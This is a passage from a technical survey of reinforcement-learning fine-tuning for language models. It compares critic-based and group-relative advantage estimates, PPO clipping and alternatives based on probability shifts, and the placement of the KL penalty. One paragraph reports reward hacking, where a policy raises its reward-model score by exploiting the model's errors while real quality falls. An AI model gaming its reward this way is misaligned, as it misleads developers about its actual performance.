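| Dr. GRPO | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Several completions per prompt |
| GRPO | 1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 | Several completions per prompt |

RLOO and Dr. GRPO differ only in the scale of the advantage. In Dr. GRPO, a completion's own score makes up $1/G$ of the mean for its group of $G$ completions, which shrinks the advantage to $(G-1)/G$ of RLOO's. Lambert proves that multiplying by $G/(G-1)$ recovers RLOO exactly. With four completions the factor is 4/3, and a change in the learning rate can compensate for it.

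GRPO's division is a bigger change. Scores of 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages as 3, 1, 0 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3 means that people prefer the better text 95% of the time, and a gap of 0.03 means 51%. So GRPO can make a full-sized update from what is practically a coin toss. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by 3 instead of 4 inside the root, gives 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71, with the same problem.)

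GRPO's division by the standard deviation has some merit when rewards are simply right or wrong. Suppose a model generates 16 completions for each of two prompts, solving one prompt eight times and the other once. If a prompt's weight is the sum of its absolute advantages, the harder prompt gets 48% of the easier one's weight under GRPO, but 23% under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. Lambert notes that removing the division reduces the weight of hard prompts, where the model may learn most from a rare success. It also reduces the weight of prompts that the model nearly always solves, from which it has less to learn.

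When all the scores in a group are equal, RLOO and Dr. GRPO give every completion an advantage of 0. GRPO's formula gives 0/0, which implementations usually turn into 0 by adding a small constant to the denominator. Either way, the model learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt, and the computation used to generate the completions is wasted. Equal scores are common when answers are scored only as right or wrong. With groups of 16, a model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets every attempt right in 19% of groups, and one that solves it 99% of the time does so in 85%. In the 90% case, a critic that predicts 0.9 would still give each success an advantage of 0.1.

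### The case against critics in 2024

Ahmadian and colleagues made the best-known case for dropping the critic, using two models that are now old, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B. They trained on two preference datasets, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). For the final comparison, GPT-4 judged each model's outputs against the datasets' original completions.

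They first varied $\lambda$ for PPO with Llama on HH, using values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Higher values gave higher rewards, so accepting more noise was better than accepting bias from the critic. They attributed this to how concentrated a fine-tuned model's predictions are. After the first token, their Llama model put about 60% of its probability on a single token at each step and more than 90% on the top 16 of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

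The win rates below are in per cent. "Vanilla policy gradient" is the paper's name for the version with a learned baseline, $\lambda=1$ and no clipping.

| Method | Baseline | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic, with GAE | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic, $\lambda=1$ | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
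| RLOO, two samples | The other completion | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four samples | The other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

These results, which people often cite against critics, include a vanilla policy gradient that also has a critic. On HH with Llama, it beat PPO by 20.3 points. Replacing its critic with a moving average added only 3 points, and RLOO with four samples added another 8.8. Having a critic therefore did little harm on that task, and most of PPO's deficit came from how PPO used its critic or from its other settings. On TL;DR, however, the largest gain came from comparing completions of the same prompt.

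There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these gaps. RLOO samples more completions per prompt, so part of its lead over methods that sample one probably comes from the additional text. RLOO with two samples beat RLOO with four on HH with Pythia, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little. The Llama model trained with PPO produced answers averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, and very short answers seldom win such comparisons. The short answers may have been caused by the critic bias that Yuan and colleagues later described, or by a poorly tuned PPO baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check their results against human judges.

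### Repairing the critic for long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance made two repairs to PPO in their value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). The first is value pretraining, in which they freeze the policy before reinforcement learning starts, generate answers with it, and train the critic to predict the scores. The second, decoupled GAE, uses one $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages and another for the critic's training targets. The policy keeps a value such as 0.95, which reduces noise, while the critic uses $\lambda=1$ and so learns from the final score itself. With a single $\lambda$ of 0.95, the target for an early token in a long text consists almost entirely of the critic's own later predictions.

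They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, and tested it on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). With texts limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of the problems, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO solved 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%, although GRPO was slightly better on a set of graduate-level science questions. Pretraining the critic for 100 steps gave a higher AIME score than 50 or 150 steps, perhaps because the critic had begun to overfit by 150.

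The best $\lambda$ for the policy also differed from what Ahmadian and colleagues had found. AIME accuracy was 34.3% at $\lambda = 0.9$, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Length could explain the difference. In a text of several thousand tokens, the final score gives very little information about any one token, so even an imperfect critic can reduce noise enough to justify its bias. A short summary has less noise to reduce. The critic's quality could also explain the difference, since Yuan and colleagues had pretrained theirs. The two studies also differ in model, task and type of reward, so comparing them is not enough to identify the cause.

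Using an arbitrary value function to compute the policy's advantages can add bias when $\lambda$ is below 1, because the formula then includes predictions for later prefixes as well as $V(s_t)$. Yuan and colleagues argue in the VC-PPO paper that it adds no bias, but this is true only of the $V(s_t)$ term.

A month later, much of the same team extended the recipe. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and let the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the text:

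$$\lambda_{\text{policy}}=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The weights in the GAE sum add up to roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$, which one can read as the number of future tokens that count towards an advantage. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 gives 20 tokens whatever the length of the text. The length-adaptive formula gives $\alpha l$ tokens for a text of length $l$. At the paper's setting of $\alpha=0.05$, that is 5 tokens in a text of 100 and 500 tokens in a text of 10,000.

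VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ordinary PPO scored 5, and DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, scored 50. Removing value pretraining from VAPO lowered the score to 11, removing decoupled GAE lowered it to 33, and fixing $\lambda$ lowered it to 45. Four other changes, to the clipping range, the loss and the sampling, each added 5 to 14 points. One of these was sampling 16 answers to each prompt. VAPO benefited from this group sampling even though it had a critic, since the score fell to 55 when the team generated the same total number of answers from 16 times as many prompts, with one answer each.

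### One attempt per prompt

Hou and colleagues avoid groups because they train agents asynchronously, updating the policy as attempts come in, and the attempts vary enormously in length. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in a group to finish, and by then the others come from an older version of the policy. An agent that works with real users may also get only one attempt at each request. Their method, single-rollout asynchronous optimisation (SAO), therefore uses a critic and one attempt per prompt.

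They update the critic twice for every policy update so that it keeps up with the changing policy. They also freeze its attention layers, where they found the gradients unstable. For transcripts with tool output, GAE jumps from the last token of one action to the first token of the next, so the critic never has to estimate the value of text that the model did not write.

The tests used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. SAO and GRPO both trained on 128 attempts per batch, SAO with one attempt at each of 128 prompts and GRPO with eight attempts at each of 16 prompts. Both used the same correction for out-of-date samples. SAO scored 97.3% on AIME 2025, against 93.5% for GRPO, and 74.8% against 70.8% on BeyondAIME, a harder set. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software issues, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO 27.0%. With only one critic update per policy update, SAO's BeyondAIME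 score dropped to 69.8%, slightly below GRPO's.

Hou and colleagues also tried replacing the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt. With this baseline, the model scored 79.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, compared with 80.4% and 53.3% before training. Training with the running average therefore achieved almost nothing, although they call the result decent. In a separate writing task, they changed the rewarded style during training, and the critic adapted to each change faster than an average of the last 128 rewards.

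SAO was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to smaller models, shorter tasks or ordinary RLHF. The two approaches are beginning to merge. *Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up to SAO, combines a critic with group-relative estimates and extends the tests to software tasks of up to 300 turns.

### Best Practice Critic Optimization

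In the most careful diagnosis so far, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (BPCO; Qi, Zhou and Lee, August 2026) changed one component of a standard PPO implementation at a time. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematical problems that the model could already solve. A sound optimiser should raise the reward on such a set to nearly 100%, so a failure points to the optimiser rather than to a lack of ability in the model. It also tracked accuracy on AIME 2025 to detect overfitting.

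They first tested clipping rules. Under PPO's usual rule, the reward rose and then collapsed, even at $\lambda=1$. Training became stable when they limited the absolute change in each token's probability instead of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made training unstable again, which suggested that critic errors were now affecting the update. They kept $\lambda=0.99$ as a stress test for the next changes.

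Next they bounded the critic's predictions. If rewards are 0 or 1, the expected reward from any prefix must lie between 0 and 1, but the usual linear output layer can return any number, and theirs returned values well outside the range. They passed its output $z$ through a scaled arctangent:

$$V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan z\Big)$$

An output of 0 then becomes 0.5, and an output of 10 becomes 0.97. With this change, the training reward approached 1 even at $\lambda=0.99$.

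As in VC-PPO, they trained the critic to predict the final reward itself (a Monte Carlo target). This change revealed a problem with explained variance, the share of the variation in the targets that the critic accounts for, which practitioners often monitor. With targets built at $\lambda=0.99$, explained variance rose quickly to almost 1 while training remained unstable. Those targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so a high value showed only that the critic could reproduce them. Explained variance became informative again when they measured it against actual rewards.

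The fourth change was to stop normalising advantages. Many PPO implementations subtract the mean advantage of the batch and divide by its standard deviation:

$$\tilde A_t=\frac{\hat A_t-\bar A}{\sigma_A}$$

As a policy approaches the best it can do, its advantages shrink, and the updates should shrink with them. Dividing by the standard deviation scales them back up, including the noise, much as GRPO does within a single prompt. Subtracting the mean can also turn a positive advantage negative. In a batch with advantages of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.15, so three actions that did better than expected become less likely. Without normalisation, the training reward was about the same, and accuracy on AIME held up better.

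Qi and colleagues tested the last two changes separately, one of which was length-adaptive GAE with $\alpha=0.4$. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but AIME accuracy soon declined, while $\lambda=1$ avoided the decline but learned more slowly. The adaptive version gave the best compromise. Depending on $\alpha$, the advantages of early tokens can depend almost wholly on the critic or mainly on the outcome, because the final residual reaches the first token with a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ regardless of length. This weight is 0.08 in BPCO, 0.51 in SAO (which uses $\alpha=1.5$) and practically zero in VAPO.

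The other change gives the critic privileged information that the policy never sees, such as the reference answer to a problem. This is legitimate because the critic is used only during training. The prompt already determines the answer, so providing it does not change the value the critic should predict and only makes that value easier to learn. On the 1,460 problems, the reward rose faster when the critic had the answer, but AIME accuracy peaked earlier and then fell, a sign of overfitting. On a larger set of about 40,300 problems, giving the critic the answer improved both the reward and AIME accuracy.

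### One response against sixteen

On the larger set, Qi and colleagues compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO and an older critic recipe. BPCO sampled one response per prompt and Dr. GRPO sixteen, with the same total number of responses per iteration and the same clipping. The older recipe had a critic with Monte Carlo targets and length-adaptive GAE, but kept the unbounded output layer and the normalised advantages. BPCO beat both other methods with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With two 30-billion-parameter models, it beat Dr. GRPO on one and performed about equally well on the other, and it beat the older recipe on both models.

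The comparison with the older critic shows the combined effect of bounding the values and leaving the advantages unnormalised, because nothing else differed. Bounding appears to matter more. When Qi and colleagues reversed each change separately on the larger set, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy, while normalising the advantages again did only modest harm.

The reason BPCO beat Dr. GRPO is less clear. With an equal number of responses, BPCO used 16 times as many different prompts per iteration, and that variety may have helped independently of the critic. VAPO's ablation suggests otherwise, since fewer prompts with more answers worked slightly better there. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison, which matches the number of responses, leaves out the critic's computation and memory.

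### What remains of the objection to critics

Common recipes almost certainly trained critics badly. They initialised the critic from a network trained for a different task and used the critic's own predictions as its training targets. Correcting such faults took PPO from far behind GRPO to ahead of it on long reasoning tasks, so the broader conclusion that critics do not suit language models no longer holds.

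The narrower claim that short preference tasks do not need a critic still stands, partly because the newer work has hardly tested it. VC-PPO, VAPO and SAO dealt mainly with mathematics and code. BPCO came closest to ordinary preference training with a set of open-ended prompts, where a language model graded the answers against a written rubric. BPCO learned faster there, but Dr. GRPO eventually reached about the same level. Bounding the critic also requires a known reward range, which a Bradley–Terry reward model does not provide because its scores can shift by an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

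RLOO is a sensible starting point for short answers scored by a reward model. It cancels any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, and it doesn't require training a critic. A critic is worth the extra memory when texts run to thousands of tokens or the policy generates only one completion per prompt, but even then only if it is pretrained and its predictions are checked against actual rewards.

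## Limiting how far an update moves the model

Preference fine-tuning usually limits the policy's movement in two ways. Clipping compares the policy with the model that sampled the current batch, so it limits movement during training on that batch. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model throughout the run.

Neither clipping nor the KL penalty can replace the other. Even if clipping worked perfectly and let a token's probability grow by a factor of at most 1.2 per batch, the probability could still grow by a factor of 38 over 20 batches, because the sampling model is updated after every batch. The KL penalty depends only on the policy's total distance from the reference model, however many updates it took to get there.

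### Clipping in 2024

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama on the HH dialogues using PPO with and without clipping, and the reward curves hardly differed. They then removed the probability ratio as well, with $\lambda=1$, which leaves the plain policy gradient, and the reward if anything rose slightly. Across all their models and datasets, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average.

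Their training settings explain much of this. They took only two gradient steps per batch, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and clipping could act only on the second step. Because these settings produced small updates anyway, the experiment doesn't show that large updates are harmless.

### What a probability ratio misses

In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that ratio clipping is poorly suited to large vocabularies. The theory behind PPO limits the total variation between the old and new policies, which is half the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ over tokens sampled from the old policy. PPO checks $|\rho_t-1|$ only for the token that was actually sampled, so it estimates this average from a single sample. With tens of thousands of possible tokens, many of them very unlikely, that one ratio depends heavily on how rare the sampled token was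 under the old policy.

Two tokens illustrate the problem, one that has become more likely after receiving a positive advantage and one that has become less likely after receiving a negative advantage.

| Change in the token's probability | Ratio | PPO, with a band of 0.8 to 1.2 | Probability moved | DPPO, with $\delta=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Blocks any further rise | 0.0099 | Allows it |
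| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Allows a further fall | 0.19 | Blocks it |

PPO stops the update that moved about 1% of the probability and lets through the one that moved 19%. Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), the method that Qi and colleagues propose, multiplies each token's term $\rho_t\hat A_t$ by a mask that depends on a divergence $D_t$:

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }\hat A_t>0,\ \rho_t>1\text{ and }D_t>\delta\\0&\text{if }\hat A_t<0,\ \rho_t<1\text{ and }D_t>\delta\\1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

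Like PPO's clipping, the mask never blocks an update that brings the policy back towards the sampling model. Computing the divergence over the full vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the sampled token:

$$D_t=\big|\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big|$$

The single-token rule can miss shifts in probability among the other tokens. However, a version that also tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same, so the omission seems to matter little in practice. BPCO, the critic-based method described earlier, uses the single-token rule to limit its updates.

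Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that DPPO amounts to PPO with an allowed range for the probability ratio that varies by token, from $1-\delta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ to $1+\delta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. With $\delta=0.15$, DPPO is stricter than ordinary PPO for tokens whose old probability was above 0.75 and looser for all others.

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with two baselines, GRPO with a wider upper bound and CISPO, in five configurations of Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 13,000 maths problems. DPPO learned faster than the baselines and finished with higher AIME scores, and some baseline runs collapsed during training.

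Four of those five runs used $\delta=0.2$ for the single-token rule. PPO's lower bound lets a token lose at most 20% of its probability, which is never more than 0.2 in absolute terms, so at this threshold DPPO allows every decrease that PPO allows, including the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. DPPO's advantage over GRPO in those runs therefore probably came from letting unlikely tokens change more, and hardly at all from blocking large shifts in likely ones. A variant that uses KL divergence with a threshold of 0.05 does block that fall, and it also beat the baselines.

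### More room for unlikely tokens

Others had already noticed that PPO limits how much an unlikely token's probability can rise. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.08, which can rise by only 0.016 before PPO clips it. The usual remedy, Clip-Higher from DAPO, raises the upper bound on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower bound at 0.8, so the token's probability can rise by 0.022.

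Clip-Higher is meant to preserve entropy, the variety in the policy's output. Clipping at the upper bound reduces variety by stopping unlikely but successful tokens from gaining probability, while clipping at the lower bound increases it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the effect of upper-bound clipping is stronger when the band is symmetric, so entropy falls even if the rewards are random.

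A fixed bound slows the growth of a rare token's probability but does not prevent it. If the probability can grow by at most a factor of 1.2 per batch, it needs 46 batches to rise from 0.0001 to 0.4. With a factor of 1.28, it needs 34. These figures assume that the token has a positive advantage in every batch. The policy will seldom sample a token with a probability of 0.0001, so the real delay is far longer.

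CISPO, introduced with the MiniMax-M1 model, drops the block altogether. It caps the weight on a token's gradient but always keeps the gradient:

$$\min(\rho_t,\,C)\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

For the token whose ratio reached 100, PPO's update is zero, while CISPO with $C=3$ keeps raising the token's probability with a weight of 3. Capping the weight reduces noise, but this formula does not stop the policy from moving further.

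Qi and colleagues tested which bound matters by removing one or both for tokens with a probability below 0.1, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Removing only the upper bound, an extreme form of Clip-Higher, barely changed the speed of learning. Removing only the lower bound made learning much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed and the reward fell. Removing both worked best. In this test, learning sped up more when the limit on suppressing unlikely tokens in failed answers was removed than when the limit on promoting them in successful answers was removed, contrary to the reasoning behind Clip-Higher.

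The same paper lists the tokens that PPO's rule clips most often and describes many of them as essential to reasoning, such as digits and the words "Wait" and "Since". The lists also include "the" and commas. They rank tokens by the number of times clipping affected them, which favours common tokens, so they are weak evidence that clipping disproportionately affects important steps.

### One ratio for a whole completion

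As shown earlier, the probability ratio of a whole completion reaches 7.3 when each of its 200 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, and falls to 0.13 when each has a ratio of 0.99. These are the correct importance weights, but they vary too much to be useful. To keep the completion's ratio below 1.2, the average token ratio would have to stay below 1.0009.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios instead:

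$$s(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\rho_t\Big)$$

In the example, the length-normalised ratio is 1.01 whether the text has 200 tokens or 2,000. GSPO clips this single number, so each update either uses the whole completion or leaves it out. GSPO needs a far narrower clipping range than the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, because the token ratios of a 200-token completion with a geometric mean ratio of 1.2 multiply to about $7\times10^{15}$.

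Taking the mean can cancel out large changes in individual tokens. If 100 tokens double in probability and 100 halve, $s$ is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. The mean is also no longer the correct importance weight, so GSPO introduces some bias while reducing noise. It suits settings where one score covers the whole text, but works poorly if a few tokens cause most of the trouble.

Token-level methods have a bias of a different kind. They reweight each token separately and ignore how a change in one token affects which later texts the policy reaches. Qi and colleagues bound the resulting error in the estimated improvement by

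$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,\big(D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}\big)^2$$

where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward and $D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}$ is the largest total variation at any position. With rewards between 0 and 1, a text of 200 tokens and a total variation of only 0.01, the bound is already about 8. Since the expected reward cannot change by more than 1, the bound guarantees nothing at that point, let alone at DPPO's threshold of 0.15. The theory gives a reason to measure shifts in probability, but the size of $\delta$ comes from experiments. (A second bound in the paper grows only linearly with length, but in this example it also comes to 8.)

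### Stale samples and mismatched software

Ahmadian and colleagues removed clipping without harm, but later groups saw training collapse without a limit on updates, and sometimes with one. This may be partly because trainers now take more gradient steps on each batch, so the samples are more out of date by the last step. Another possible cause is that large projects generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Rounding and small differences in implementation give the two programs slightly different probabilities even when the weights are identical. The probability ratios therefore differ from 1 on the first gradient step, and they can differ greatly for rare tokens.

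Staleness alone can destabilise training. The experiments in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* reused each batch up to 16 times, on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. GRPO became unstable at about 8 uses and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations. Splitting a fresh batch into as many as eight smaller updates did not cause collapse, but combining such splits with four uses of each batch sometimes did. GRPO used clipping in all these runs, so they show that clipping fails under heavy reuse, but they don't show that a run needs it.

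The best evidence on the mismatch comes from a test by Qi and colleagues, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 1,460 solvable problems that the BPCO experiments also used, with four gradient steps per batch. With no limit on the updates, the gap between the two programs' probabilities grew until training collapsed. DPPO kept the gap small and reached a nearly perfect reward. They then changed only the baseline for measuring the policy's movement. Following common practice, they used probabilities that the training software had recomputed for the old weights instead of those that the generation software had used. The limit no longer covered the mismatch, and training collapsed again.

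A very loose limit was enough to prevent this. Starting from the version with no limit, Qi and colleagues blocked only those updates in which a token from a failed answer had lost at least 0.5 of probability, and training became stable. Such updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. With the threshold at 0.8 training still collapsed. Capping the weights at 3, as CISPO does, made the collapse come sooner, perhaps because the cap weakens the signal from rare tokens. (In their larger runs, Qi and colleagues nevertheless capped the weights at 5 by default.)

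The mismatch cannot explain everything. Yao and colleagues also trained without any limit in six settings, and accuracy eventually dropped in three of them. The most notable drop, from 25% to 17%, occurred in a 4-billion-parameter model at ordinary numerical precision. This was not one of the cases where the two programs disagree most, which are low-precision runs and mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only some of their parts).

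Length probably contributes as well. If 0.5% of token updates are dangerous, there is on average one such token in every four 50-token answers, but 40 in a single 8,000-token solution. Ahmadian and colleagues also kept a KL penalty throughout, while many reasoning runs omit it.

Stale samples and mismatched software therefore both cause instability, but how much each contributes is unknown. Repeating the 2024 preference experiments on current software, with clipping on and off, would help to separate their effects. The 2024 result is still a reasonable guide for short answers and two gradient steps per batch. In any other setting, it is safer to keep a limit on the update and to compute the ratios from the probabilities recorded during generation. Qi and colleagues estimate that not recomputing these probabilities also reduces the computation needed for training by about a quarter.

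### A smooth penalty instead of a cut-off

Clipping and masking both switch a token's gradient off when it crosses a boundary. They stop pushing it outwards, but they don't bring it back. Clipping-free policy optimisation (CFPO) replaces the clipped term with a quadratic penalty:

$$\rho_t\hat A_t-\frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t-1)^2$$

With a positive advantage, this expression is largest at $\rho_t=1+\epsilon$, which is PPO's upper bound. The action in the earlier example has an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.5, so its gradient is zero under clipping. Under CFPO with $\epsilon=0.2$, the slope with respect to the ratio is $2-10\times0.5=-3$, so the update lowers the ratio.

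The CFPO experiments included ordinary preference training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using RLOO's advantages and two completions per prompt. CFPO differed from the method it was compared with only in using a penalty instead of clipping.

| Measure | Before RL | RLOO with clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, % | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval win rate corrected for length, % | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
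| IFEval (following exact instructions), % | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 |

RLOO's answers grew longer during training, so most of its gain on AlpacaEval disappears after the correction for length. CFPO preserved more of the model's other abilities, but it also raised the reward more slowly, and the experiment used default settings for both methods, so a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have given RLOO some of the same benefit. On reasoning tasks, CFPO tolerated more reuse of each batch than GRPO. However, two of the three base models trained with CFPO still broke down when each batch was used 16 times, and the same two scored lower with CFPO than with GRPO on grade-school mathematics.

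CFPO's penalty still depends on the ratio, so it has the same problem with rare tokens. The penalty multiplies a token's ordinary gradient by $1-|\rho_t-1|/\epsilon$ when the token's probability has moved in the direction of its advantage. For the token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, the multiplier is $1-99/0.2=-494$. Such cases may not be unusual, since Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 0.01 or less.

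Their own method, divergence regularised policy optimisation (DRPO), scales the penalty by the token's old probability:

$$\rho_t\hat A_t-\frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\delta}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,(\rho_t-1)^2$$

The multiplier becomes $1-D_t/\delta$, where $D_t$ is the shift in probability that DPPO uses. With $\delta=0.15$, the rare token keeps 93% of its gradient. The token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80 gets a multiplier of −0.27, which gently pushes its probability back up.

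In all six settings, DRPO matched or exceeded the best baseline's accuracy on AIME. GRPO and the ratio-based penalty often collapsed, especially at low numerical precision. A variant that applied the penalty only beyond DPPO's boundary did about as well as the full method, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from pulling back tokens that have crossed it.

These results are hard to use because the paper gives 12.5 as the threshold for both smooth penalties, but a probability cannot shift by more than 1. Taken literally, 12.5 would keep DRPO's multiplier between 0.92 and 1.08, which would hardly limit the update, and would put the other penalty's upper boundary at a ratio of 13.5. The figure may be a coefficient on some other scale. Until that is clear, the comparison is not evidence against CFPO at its usual setting of 0.2.

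### Distance from the reference model

Even a good limit on each update does not stop a policy from moving too far over a whole run. Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a learned reward model. After 150 steps, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 59.4% to 80.9% with DPPO and to 77.1% with GRPO. Between steps 150 and 450, DPPO's score from the reward model kept rising, from 51 to 70, but its AlpacaEval score fell. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model.

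The KL penalty addresses this problem. Ahmadian and colleagues put it in the reward, whereas GRPO has it in the loss, and the placement matters because the two versions compute the gradient differently. The correct gradient, for a completion treated as one action, is

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

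If the penalty is in the reward, the trainer treats it as a constant and the policy gradient multiplies it by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. If it is in the loss, the software differentiates the penalty itself while holding the samples fixed. A formula that estimates the size of the divergence well can still give the wrong gradient when used in the reward or in the loss. Tang and Munos pointed out gradient errors of this kind in 2025.

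Three estimates are in common use. With $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, they are

$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u$$

The toy policy from earlier has four completions and one adjustable weight for each. The reference model picks each completion with probability 0.25, while the policy now picks A with probability 0.7 and B, C and D with probability 0.1 each. The true divergence is 0.45, and its gradient with respect to A's weight is 0.41.

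| Estimate | Average value (true: 0.45) | Average gradient if placed in the reward (true: 0.41) | Average gradient if placed in the loss (true: 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| $k_3$ | 0.45 | −0.04 | 0.45 |

The plain log ratio, $k_1$, works as a penalty in the reward, but it has no average effect in the loss because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero. The monitoring curve for the divergence would look normal in both cases. The estimator $k_2$ overestimates the divergence but gives exactly the right gradient when used in the loss.

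Many implementations of GRPO put $k_3$ in the loss because it is never negative and gives a less noisy estimate. Its average gradient there is the gradient of a different divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, with the two models swapped. The difference is small in the toy case, but if the policy picks A with probability 0.997 and each of the others with 0.001, the true gradient is 0.02 and $k_3$ gives 0.75. Nearly all of that average comes from the three samples in a thousand that are not A, so the penalty is tiny on most updates and very large on a few. Putting $k_3$ in the reward is worse, because its average gradient can then have the wrong sign, as in the table.

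Treating each token as an action introduces another error, because a per-token penalty in the loss leaves out each token's influence on later tokens. In the earlier example with log ratios of 4, 1 and 0, a penalty in the reward counts 5 against the first token (at $\lambda=1$), which includes this influence, whereas a per-token $k_2$ in the loss counts only 4. Computing the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position reduces the noise but still leaves out this influence. With stale samples, the penalty in the loss also needs its own importance weights, which the GRPO objective in the CFPO paper omits.

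GRPO's division by the standard deviation also distorts the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the earlier example, two sets of scores that differed by a factor of 100 produced the same advantages. A penalty in the loss is the same for both, so relative to the original rewards it is 100 times weaker for the larger scores. A penalty subtracted from the reward before the division stays in the same units as the reward. For preference training with a reward model, the simplest correct choice is $k_1$ in the reward with RLOO or another baseline that doesn't rescale.

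Even a correctly computed KL penalty may preserve less of a model's abilities than the limit on each update does. Setting the KL coefficient to zero in the CFPO experiments lowered the average score on the six general benchmarks from 0.531 to 0.505 for RLOO, mostly because of one mathematics test, and from 0.577 to 0.572 for CFPO. Replacing clipping with the quadratic penalty therefore preserved more of the model's abilities than the default KL penalty did. A larger KL coefficient might have reversed that order, but the experiments did not include one.

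## Using comparisons instead of absolute scores

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores fits the comparisons equally well. Some optimisers cancel this constant, while others let it affect the updates. A third group of methods trains directly on the comparisons, without using scores.

### Equivalent rewards

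Wu and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+\delta(x)$$

Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, but they can rank completions of different prompts differently. If a poem scores 2 and a recipe written for another prompt scores 1, adding 5 to the score of every completion of the recipe prompt reverses their order without changing any predicted preference.

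PPO can still react when the scores of all completions for a prompt shift by the same amount. Suppose a prompt has completions A, B, C and D, each completion counts as one action, and the critic predicts a score of 1 for the prompt. If all four scores rise by 5 while the critic still predicts 1, all four advantages also rise by 5.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
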